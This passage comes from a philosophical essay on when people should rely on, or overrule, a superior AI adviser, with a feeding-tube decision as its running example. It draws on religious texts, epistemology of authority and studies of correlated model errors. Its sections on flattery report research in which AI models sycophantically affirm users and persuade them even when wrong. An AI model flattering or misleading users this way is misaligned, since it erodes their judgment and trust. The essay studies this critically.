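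Peirats and Arteaga's argument about past data is too strong. The nurse also learned from past cases, and the diagnostic system mentioned at the start did better than physicians on complex ones. Almost any current chatbot would advise against handing a weapon back to an enemy, though that is weak evidence because the example is so old. They are more persuasive about exceptions that depend on something nobody has recorded, such as the father's remark about his neighbour's tube. A system that reads only medical files will miss that remark, but one that asked the daughter what her father used to say about illness might learn of it. Much of what they call blindness may therefore be missing information. They would have AI handle standard cases and people handle the exceptions. This would work only if people kept noticing exceptions, which is hard after seeing the system get the last two hundred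 cases right.

In *Among His Own Kin and in His Own House*, Courtois (2025) argues that people become prudent partly through one another, by talking things over, following good examples and accepting correction. Even if an AI's advice were perfect, someone who got answers from it might feel self-sufficient and never practise the humility of asking another person. Courtois thinks technology should lead people to meet others rather than replace those meetings.

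*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. In its experiment, people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real-world social contacts. By the end, they were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. When participants could choose, most preferred the flattering AI to more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. These results may not hold for a franker AI, which might also be less pleasant to talk to.

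### Truth from any source

Maimonides gives believers a reason not to reject advice just because a machine produced it. In the introduction to his *Eight Chapters*, a work on ethics, he says he has borrowed from philosophers as well as rabbis, and tells readers to accept the truth from whoever says it. He leaves out the philosophers' names, partly because a name might turn some readers against a sound idea. Aquinas likewise quotes with approval a saying that every truth, whoever speaks it, comes from the Holy Spirit.

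This principle helps only people who can recognise the truth when they hear it. Maimonides could check a philosopher's argument for himself, but the daughter can't check a prediction about what her father would have wanted. Only he could confirm it, and he can no longer answer, so she has to decide whether to believe the source.

Solomon faces a problem of this kind in the Qur'an (27:20–28). While reviewing his birds, he finds the hoopoe missing and threatens to punish or even slaughter it unless it has a good excuse. It returns with news he has not heard, that a queen with a great throne rules Sheba and that her people worship the sun. Al-Raysuni tells the story to show that a great king can learn from someone of much lower rank, but Solomon's way of checking the news is just as useful. He says he will find out whether the hoopoe is telling the truth or lying, then gives it a letter to drop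 among the people of Sheba and tells it to watch how they respond.

Solomon doesn't have to judge the hoopoe's character, because he can check its report by sending a letter. But the report is a factual claim, and much of what people want from an adviser is harder to check. If the hoopoe had advised him to make peace with Sheba instead of threatening it, he might have waited years to learn whether the advice was good, and he would never have learned how the other choice would have turned out.

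### A virtuous adviser or a reliable one

When the asker can easily check advice, a reliable adviser is enough. Aquinas's passengers can trust a sailor about the weather without asking about his character. Character matters more when the asker can't check the advice or would find out too late that it was bad. An honest person is likely to stay honest even when nobody is watching and lying would benefit them, but Ahithophel's record as an adviser didn't assure David of that kind of honesty. For this purpose, virtue is valuable mainly as evidence of how an adviser will behave in new circumstances. Other evidence might serve as well, such as tests in which a system had a chance to deceive its users with no apparent risk of being caught.

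Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, describes a minimal definition of virtue that an AI might meet: a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, which improves whoever has it. Tabaczek thinks it very unlikely that an AI could have virtue in Aquinas's full sense, which also involves understanding and properly ordered emotions. For most purposes, an adviser with minimal virtue would be good enough, provided that the disposition holds even when the adviser has something to gain. It would not be enough for someone who wants to learn what to aim at in life, since Aquinas thinks that people see ends rightly only through good character.

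In its "constitution" for its AI model Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", but does not define those words. It also hopes that Claude's understanding of ethics might one day surpass that of humans. *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, by Mares, reports that an audience of Thomists laughed when Jean Gové, a priest who coordinates an AI research group at the Vatican, read passages from the constitution aloud in March 2026 at the Angelicum, the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome.

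Gové complained that the document does not define the good, rank goods or identify an end at which good actions aim. This gap is serious if Claude is to teach people about ends, but less serious if it is an ordinary adviser. The nurse probably couldn't define the good either, and people don't value her advice less for that. A Thomist would reply that she has a natural inclination towards the good and that a program does not. Gové himself hoped that the constitution made Claude "a safer tool", and a safe and accurate tool may be enough for the daughter's purposes.

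Another speaker, the Dominican Alejandro Crosthwaite, said that "virtue is not correct output" but right reason in an agent that determines itself. This accurately describes what Aquinas meant, but someone who wanted only correct output could agree with it. Crosthwaite was more concerned that users' own prudence would weaken if AI replaced their judgment. Angela Knobel, a philosopher at the University of Dallas, compared AI to an opiate. She argued that moral growth is uncomfortable, that most people can't or won't do it alone, and that developers design chatbots to keep people wanting more.

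### Flattery

Much of the recent research on the honesty of AI advice concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One part of the study, which Cheng and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint, used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Other forum members had voted that these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

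In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a franker one. Those who had the flattering AI ended up 25% more certain that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, which is uncomfortably similar to Absalom's preference for Hushai.

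An AI can also flatter both sides of a quarrel. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a test with 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing the same conflict from opposite points of view. A chatbot with an "objective" persona cleared both parties of blame in 19% of the pairs. With a persona labelled "hard", presumably the most flattering, it did so in 63%. If the daughter and her brother each asked such a chatbot about their argument over the tube, both might go back to the hospital more certain that they were right.

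Human advisers flatter people too, and the forum may be an unfair comparison because its members expect to argue. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* and tried a closer comparison. Their participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47%, so the difference remained. Both very rarely challenged people outright.

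When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave everything to the charity all 20 times. In conversation, the figures it recommended averaged about £37, almost the same as those human advisers suggested. This difference doesn't show whether the model was being considerate or only agreeable. An adviser whose recommendation depends so heavily on who is listening seems to lack integrity, but the Sifra requires advice that suits the person who asks, and £97 may be too much for someone who is behind on the rent. The conversations made no detectable difference to what people gave, whichever adviser they had.

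Flattering advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or predicting the stock market. Participants stated their initial leaning, and some then discussed the task with an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In their survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the AI to drive people further apart.

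These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering AI with a franker one rather than with no advice. People may also discount flattery more easily when it concerns the stock market than their own behaviour in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned useful facts from the AI and allowed for its bias. When they made the AI even more flattering, its advice did less to bring people together, and users found it less useful.

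### Whether people can tell

If people could recognise good advisers, they could avoid bad ones, and early studies encouraged this hope. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes one in which people rated AI answers to moral dilemmas as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, too, participants rated the AI nearly a standard deviation more trustworthy than human advisers. But in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, including overall quality and how much they would rely on it.

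High ratings are weak evidence of good advice. Scientific American describes experiments with a word-search game in which people advised by top scorers did no better than people advised by low scorers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants gave higher ratings to the AI that left them less willing to apologise.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people can tell good advisers from bad. Participants answered difficult questions, mostly about science and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful AI much more than the unhelpful one, following the helpful AI 67% of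 the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they weren't told the answers, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion.

Jones and colleagues chose questions that most people find hard, so participants had little knowledge of their own to judge by. But people often seek advice for that reason. Participants who were given the correct answers could check the advice, as Solomon could once his letter had reached Sheba. The daughter will never learn the correct answer, so her own experience of the system can't teach her whether to trust it. She has to rely on the researchers who tested it on other patients.

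## One superior adviser or many counsellors

Someone who can't check an adviser's answer can at least ask another adviser, and three verses in Proverbs recommend having many. According to Proverbs 11:14, a people without guidance falls, but there is safety in an abundance of counsellors. In 15:22, plans fail for lack of counsel and succeed with many advisers, and in 24:6 many counsellors bring victory in war. The reason given each time is the result, so it isn't clear that the advice would still apply if one adviser reliably did better than many.

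In his article on docility, Aquinas quotes "Stand in the multitude of the ancients" from Ecclesiasticus, a wisdom book in the Catholic Bible. But earlier in the same chapter (6:6), its author tells readers to be at peace with many but to take only one in a thousand as a counsellor. A superior AI might qualify as that counsellor.

The most relevant Islamic text is a report about Ali, the Prophet's cousin and later the fourth caliph. Ali asks what to do about a matter that neither the Qur'an nor the Prophet's example covers. The Prophet tells him to gather knowledgeable believers, consult them, and not settle the matter on one person's opinion. The report is weak evidence, because Ibn Abd al-Barr, the eleventh-century scholar from Córdoba who recorded it, said that two of its transmitters were not strong. The commentator al-Qannuji, whom al-Raysuni quotes, found the same idea in verse 42:38,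 which he took to mean that believers don't consider one person's view to the exclusion of everyone else's.

Many advisers could help in three ways. Their mistakes may cancel out, they may bring different experience and interests, and any one of them will find it harder to control the person they advise. Aquinas makes the point about experience elsewhere in the *Summa*, where he derives *consilium*, the Latin word for counsel, from people sitting together and says that one person notices what another misses.

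### Independent mistakes

Suppose the daughter asks five people whether her father would have refused the feeding tube. Each is right 70% of the time, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. If she goes with the majority, she will be right whenever at least three of them are. There is a 17% chance that all five are right, a 36% chance that exactly four are, and a 31% chance that exactly three are, for a total of about 84%. With eleven such advisers, the majority is right about 92% of the time. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if advisers err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

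A system that is right 90% of the time therefore beats the five, roughly ties with nine, and loses to the eleven. Few people have eleven advisers that good. If each were right only 60% of the time, the daughter would need about forty to match the system. If relatives do no better than chance, as in one of the estimates at the start, a majority of them does no better either, however many she consults.

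She could also ask both the system and the five people. The best weight for each opinion is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for the system and 7 to 3 for a person. The system's opinion is therefore worth about 2.6 people's, so she should follow it unless at least four of the five people disagree with it. By this rule she would be right about 92.5% of the time, more often than the system alone, even though each person is much less accurate than the system.

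Research on doctors supports this. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled diagnoses were more accurate than individual ones, and that groups of non-specialists did better than single specialists. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' answers on 2,133 written cases with those of five AI models. Most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor, yet adding one doctor's answers improved every model's accuracy. When a model's list of five diagnoses didn't include the right one, an individual doctor's list did 30% to 38% of the time. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and a doctor would probably add less to a current model, which misses fewer diagnoses.

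### Shared mistakes

When Absalom chose Hushai's bad plan over Ahithophel's good one, all the men of Israel with him agreed. Their agreement was weak evidence that the plan was good, because they had just heard the same persuasive speech.

Suppose each of the daughter's advisers is still right 70% of the time, but on half of all questions they all repeat the answer of a single source that is also right 70% of the time. On the other half, they err independently.

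| Number of advisers | Majority right if all err independently | Majority right if they share a source on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 85% |

Eleven of these advisers do worse than five independent ones, and no number of them would match the system. Copies of a single AI model are close to the extreme case, in which the advisers share a source on every question. Asking the same system five times may remove a few random errors, but if it has learned something false, all five answers will be false.

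Models from different companies may not be fully separate advisers, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

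Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it often lost the vote because the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement reflects faulty questions, such as one that nearly every model failed, which had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)".

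If *n* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent advisers. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

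Kohli estimates that comparable panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 advisers. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew people's answers at random for each question rather than following the same people throughout. But people seem to err more independently than models. Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave three models 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These were older models, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that three models making daily calls on large American stocks were worth only 1.03 advisers. Stocks may be an unusually harsh test because the models nearly always said "buy", so they were bound to be right or wrong together.

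*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between the models would predict. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one, and that any gain comes from models that fail on different questions.

Human advisers could lose their independence too, if they all ask the same AI before giving their opinions. Spiro looked for signs of this on a forecasting website by following 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts showed no clear AI influence, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The website's users were also skilled forecasters who did much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

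### Similar advice

Most of these studies used questions with a right answer, but much of what people ask advisers has none. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will score as similar even when they express different ideas, and that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. This is a good objection, but when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

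Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared human and AI advice on 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit, using an AI judge to sort the replies by approach. About 46% of the human replies were supportive and reassuring, while the rest included blunt challenges and plain practical help. For three leading AI models, the reassuring share was between 91% and nearly 100%, so a person who asked all three would mostly get the same kind of advice. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the human replies, its advice became more varied, but experienced advice-givers preferred the original model.

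AI models sometimes disagree about what kind of problem a person has. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), four models sorted 11,565 posts about relationships into 70 categories, and all four chose the same category for only 17.8% of the posts. With so many categories, some of the disagreement may be between similar ones. Still, a worried wife could benefit from consulting a second model, because it might classify her problem differently from the first.

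### An AI that has absorbed many voices

A defender of relying on one AI could reply that it already amounts to a multitude, because it learned from the writing of millions of people. Learning from many writers probably cancels some of their individual mistakes, as a vote would, and this may well be why the system is right so often. But its 90% record already includes that benefit, so the defender can't count it again. Pooling did not remove the remaining mistakes, which may include ones that most of the writers shared. Spiro found a hint of this in five subject areas, where the models' biases resembled those that human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT existed, although five areas are too few to prove much.

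The reply is stronger on range of experience. An AI can describe how a nurse, a priest and a hospital lawyer would each see the daughter's problem, and she may not know a priest or a lawyer. She would probably have to ask for these perspectives. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that when people disagreed about a moral dilemma, models tended to follow the majority and draw on a narrower set of values than people did. Telling the models to consider more values reduced the difference substantially. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt. But answers that list more considerations may still give the same advice. In an example from *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), six AI answers to a dilemma mentioned several of the people affected, and all six made the same recommendation.

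However it is prompted, an AI system can't provide information that nobody wrote down. The daughter's younger brother may have heard their father talk about his own mother's last months, and the system has no record of it. The brother also has a stake in the decision, which for al-Raysuni is reason enough to ask him. The system can predict what a brother in his position would probably want, but he may want something else, and the daughter can ask him.

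The reply fails completely on control. If the daughter hears a million voices through one system, the company that runs it can influence which of them she hears and build in its own values. A king whose only minister has read every book still depends on that minister. A second AI from another company is therefore more useful than its small contribution to accuracy suggests. If the first company slants its predictions towards feeding tubes, a competitor with no financial interest in nursing homes has no reason to do the same, and a difference between the two predictions would give the daughter some warning. A second AI would help much less against a fault that both share, such as flattery. And no number of advisers can stop people from picking the one they like best, as Rehoboam did when he chose between two groups.

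### Whether one AI is enough

One AI can be enough when the question has a right answer, the decision affects mainly the person asking, and the system has a good record on questions of that kind. If a man wants to know which of two savings accounts will pay him more over ten years, a system that is right 90% of the time would give him better counsel than five friends would. Nobody could fairly say he despised advice by relying on it, since Ecclesiasticus recommends having one counsellor in a thousand. He should probably still check whether the system's provider sells either account.

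Consulting one wiser AI isn't enough for a decision that belongs to several people, such as whether to close a town's school, because those people have a right to take part however accurate the AI is. Proverbs 11:14 also concerns the safety of a whole people rather than of one person.

The daughter's question has a right answer, and the system is probably the best single judge of it. But her brothers and the nurse may have information about her father that the system lacks, and their mistakes are more likely than another AI's to differ from the system's. If she consults only the system, she neglects counsel she could easily have had. She should ask each of them separately, before telling them what the system predicted, because she will learn much less from their agreement once they have seen the prediction.

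## When the better adviser disagrees with you

The daughter has now asked the nurse, her brothers and the hospital's system, and she still thinks her father would have wanted the feeding tube. The system predicts that he would have refused it. She remembers what he said about his neighbour's tube, and that gives her a reason to depart from the system's advice. But under step 5 of the argument from seeking counsel, weighing a known superior's advice means following it even when one disagrees, so she couldn't act on that reason.

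### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends something close to step 5. Like the AI preemptionism that Lange rejects, her view is that a recognised authority's belief should *replace* one's own reasons. She calls this pre-emption. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, uses Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He knows he is late, but he doesn't count that as a reason to drive on.

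For Zagzebski, an authority is anyone a person conscientiously judges more likely to lead them to the truth than working the question out alone. She counts GPS systems as authorities, so a system that predicts patients' wishes could be one too. But she prefers to say what a rational person "should" believe and avoids the word "duty", so her argument supports step 5 better than step 6, the duty to defer.

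Her main argument, the track-record argument, comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the daughter forms her own opinion first and then gives the system's opinion some extra weight. She does as well as the system in cases where the extra weight changes her mind, but where she keeps her own view, she is still wrong more often than the system would be. So she can match its record only by following it every time.

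An experiment with coloured lights shows the same thing. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the player has to predict the next flash. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time and try to guess when red is coming. If their guesses are no better than chance, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey also reports an argument about bias by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, which is probably the best argument for deferring. Someone who suspects that her judgment is biased can't fix it by thinking harder about the advice, because she will weigh the advice with the same biased judgment. When the daughter compares the system's prediction with her own reasons, her dread of her father giving up may determine how much weight she gives each, and she can't detect this by going over her reasons again.

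The philosopher Arnon Keren suggests suspending judgment as another response to disagreement. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also judge the evidence inconclusive, and then one should defer to that judgment. Suspending judgment wouldn't help the daughter much anyway, because the doctors need an answer and her father can't eat in the meantime.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey argues that we should treat even the best experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else we know. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way. If an expert's word replaced all the other evidence, there would be little need for a jury.

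Lackey's best objection concerns outrageous advice. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word has pre-empted all her other reasons, meaning it has replaced them, she has no grounds for thinking he is wrong. Zagzebski considers a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answers that the patient trusts her own belief about pills more than she trusts the doctor, so he stops being an authority for her. Lackey replies that the patient can reach this conclusion only by weighing the prescription against what she already knew. The reply seems right. It also explains why pre-emption is dangerous in a cult, where members' other beliefs come from the same leader and nothing he says sounds outrageous.

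Someone who always defers to an authority also has little evidence of her own to rely on if she later stops trusting it, because she never saw a need to collect any.

Lackey finds three problems with Raz's argument. It requires people to follow an authority every time, which is hard to reconcile with Zagzebski's answer about the pills. A person could also match the authority's record without replacing her own reasons, by giving its opinion so much weight that it always outweighs them. Finally, some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when one is certain that it is wrong. This objection needs more support than Lackey gives it, because people can be certain and mistaken. In the experiment with the lights, acting on hunches about red only made people's results worse. But a player who could see which switch the experimenter was reaching for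 would easily do better than the rats.

Raz seems to have noticed this, because he assumes that "there is no other relevant information available". His argument is hard to fault under that assumption, but the daughter's case doesn't meet it, because she knows about the neighbour's tube and the system has no information about it. If the system had all the information she has, Raz's argument would apply to her.

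Lackey's alternative also has a weakness when the adviser is an AI. She says that even people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. Chatbots are very good at seeming to do all this. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people almost half the time when they didn't learn the correct answers. Lackey also requires an expert to be reliable, but seeming clear and attentive is poor evidence of reliability.

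Lackey also considers a complete novice, such as someone asking a forensic scientist about gunshot residue. The novice can't judge the scientist's reasons, but she points out that he may have good evidence that the scientist is reliable, and can give the scientist's word so much weight that he is almost bound to accept it. In this case the two views recommend nearly the same behaviour. *To preempt or not to preempt*, an article on Zagzebski's theory, takes the sensible middle position that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

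### What a disagreement is worth

How much a disagreement should worry the less accurate party depends partly on how often each party is right. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the diagnostic system mentioned at the start. The system runs several AI agents as a panel that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. On typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

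Suppose a physician and the system each diagnose 100 such patients, their errors are independent, and they never choose the same wrong diagnosis. Both will be right about 38 times, the system alone about 42 times, the physician alone about 9 times, and neither about 11 times. They will disagree in about 62 cases. In those, the system will be right 68% of the time, the physician 15%, and neither 17%.

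A physician who knows only that he and the system disagree should therefore prefer its diagnosis to his own. But it is slightly more likely that both are wrong than that he is right, so if there is time, ordering another test may be better than accepting either diagnosis.

He can do better than always following the system if he can tell when it has made a mistake. Always following it would give him the correct diagnosis in 80 out of 100 cases. Overruling it in only the 9 cases where he alone is right would raise that to 89. But the system alone is right in 42 cases, so to gain anything, he has to be more than about 4.7 times as likely to overrule it when he alone is right as when it alone is right. If he overrules it in 60% of the cases where he alone is right and 10% of those where it alone is right, his accuracy rises to about 81%. If the second figure is 20%, his accuracy falls to 77%.

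Assuming that the physician and the system make independent errors is generous, because a case that misleads one will often mislead the other. The table shows what happens if the physician is right in only a fifth of the cases the system gets wrong. It also covers the study's hardest cases, where the system scored 83% and physicians with reference materials scored 36%.

| Cases | System right when they disagree | Physician right | Neither right | Accuracy with perfect overruling |
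|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, independent errors | 68% | 15% | 17% | 89% |
| Emergency, shared difficulties | 65% | 7% | 28% | 84% |
| Hardest cases, independent errors | 76% | 9% | 16% | 89% |

The physicians were generalists, but specialists would normally see the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. In a simulation, physicians also lose the advantage of seeing the patient in person.

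The same method applies to the daughter's question. Suppose the system is right about patients' wishes 90% of the time and relatives are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Her question has only two answers, so when she and the system disagree, one of them is right, and 79% of the time it is the system. To offset those odds, she needs evidence that is nearly four times as likely if her father would have wanted the tube as if he would have refused it. His remark about the neighbour could easily be that strong. If the remark were ten times as likely, she would have a 72% chance of being right. This assumes that the 70% figure describes relatives in general, most of whom have no such memory, and that she remembers the remark accurately.

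### When people overrule AI

Experiments on whether people can tell when to overrule an AI have had mostly discouraging results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, but tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, as in step 5.

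Doctors can have a better adviser and hardly benefit from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who used it may have gained so little partly because they asked it poor questions, so the result doesn't show that overruling it was the only problem.

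In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events.

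These studies used older AI, and a more accurate system leaves people fewer mistakes to correct. They support following a superior adviser by default, but not always. The successful judges knew things the adviser didn't, a situation Raz's argument assumes doesn't arise. The daughter should ask whether she is overruling the system because of something it doesn't know or because she dislikes its answer.

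### The patient who says he must eat

Jewish law has a rule for a patient who disagrees with a better-informed adviser. On Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, Jews fast for about 25 hours, but anyone whose life may be in danger must eat. Hadran's *Yoma 83* translates the Talmud's discussion of who decides. Rabbi Yannai says that if a sick person says he needs to eat and a doctor says he doesn't, people should listen to the patient. He cites Proverbs 14:10, "The heart knows the bitterness of its soul." The rabbis ask why anyone needed to state something so obvious, and answer that people might otherwise have trusted the doctor, who has more experience of the illness. The rabbis therefore consider the reasoning behind step 5 and reject it for this case. Another rabbi, Mar bar Rav Ashi, says that the patient prevails even against a hundred doctors.

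If the doctor says the patient must eat and the patient refuses, Rabbi Yannai sides with the doctor. The reason given is that the illness may have confused him. Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Yoma.8.4* has the same two rulings, and adds that if the patient thinks he can fast and the doctor doesn't know, people should treat the case as a possible danger to life.

Both rulings end with the patient eating. The reason could be his private knowledge, since only he can feel how weak he is, or simply caution about life. These explanations support different rulings when food itself might be dangerous. *Who Determines Danger?*, a chapter from a modern guide to Jewish law, says that if the patient wants to eat and the doctor thinks eating would endanger his life, the doctor prevails, which fits caution. Shneur Zalman, who told his followers not to bring him their worldly questions, ruled differently in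 his law code. According to *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, he would heed the patient even if a hundred doctors said the food would harm him. This fits the private knowledge explanation, although "harm" may mean something less than a danger to life.

Other details of the code suggest that the patient's knowledge matters. If he says he doesn't know whether he needs food, and a doctor says he doesn't need it, he has to fast. Shneur Zalman explains that most patients don't understand their illnesses. But if the patient is himself an expert doctor, his "I don't know" is enough to let him eat. And if a patient wants to fast and one of two doctors agrees with him, nobody assumes he is confused.

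An AI would take the doctor's place in these rules. The modern guide treats Jewish and non-Jewish doctors alike because what matters is whether they are trustworthy, though the doctor should also take the fast and human life seriously. If a trustworthy system told a sick woman that she must eat, she should eat, even if she felt able to fast. If it told her that she could safely fast but she felt that she couldn't, she should still eat, however good its record. The rule allows deference on most medical questions, but a patient's own sense of her condition takes priority, at least when ignoring it might kill her.

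The daughter isn't the patient and can't feel what her father feels. Her private knowledge is only a memory of what he said. In her case, both that memory and caution about life favour the tube. If he had instead told her in the car that he could never live like that, her memory would conflict with caution, and rabbis who have written about dying patients disagree about how far caution should go.

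### Consulting one's heart

The best-known Islamic text on disagreeing with advisers is a hadith about Wabisa ibn Ma'bad, a Companion who asked the Prophet about righteousness. The Prophet told him to consult his heart. He said that righteousness is what leaves the soul and the heart at ease, and sin is what keeps troubling them, whatever rulings people give. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century scholar, graded the report "good" and included it in his popular collection of forty hadith. Ibn Rajab, commenting on the collection a century later, found weaknesses in the chain of transmission but knew of similar reports.

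If the heart could overrule any adviser, there would be little point in asking one. Ibn Rajab applies the hadith only to people of sound faith, and only when a ruling rests on a scholar's opinion or inclination. When the scholar has clear evidence from the law, the believer should follow it even if uneasy. For example, a traveller who feels guilty about breaking the Ramadan fast may still break it. He also mentions the Companions at Hudaybiyya, whose unease didn't excuse them from obeying the Prophet.

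Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, holds that a troubled heart is a reason to refrain from what a scholar permits, but an untroubled heart doesn't justify doing what a scholar forbids. He also warns that some people doubt everything and others accept anything, so neither can rely on their hearts. His rule resembles the one about Yom Kippur, since both give the individual's own sense the most weight when it helps to avoid the worse mistake, which is death for the patient and sin for Wabisa.

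The hadith therefore protects a person's moral certainty more than his knowledge of facts. Suppose a builder asks an AI whether he has to tell a customer that he used a cheaper material, and the AI correctly says that the contract doesn't require it. If he still feels uneasy, his unease may be good evidence that he is about to cheat someone, but it isn't evidence that the AI has misread the contract. He can defer to the AI on the legal question and still tell the customer.

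The hadith is less useful to the daughter, because her unease about refusing the tube might be grief rather than a moral warning, and because what her father would have chosen is a question of fact.

### A mistaken conscience

For Aquinas, conscience is an act in which a person applies what she knows to something she might do. It can be mistaken, but he argues in the *Summa* that even a mistaken conscience binds, because a person who acts against her reason chooses what she believes is evil. His example is belief in Christ, which he thinks is good and necessary for salvation. He says that someone whose reason presented it as evil would still do wrong by choosing it.

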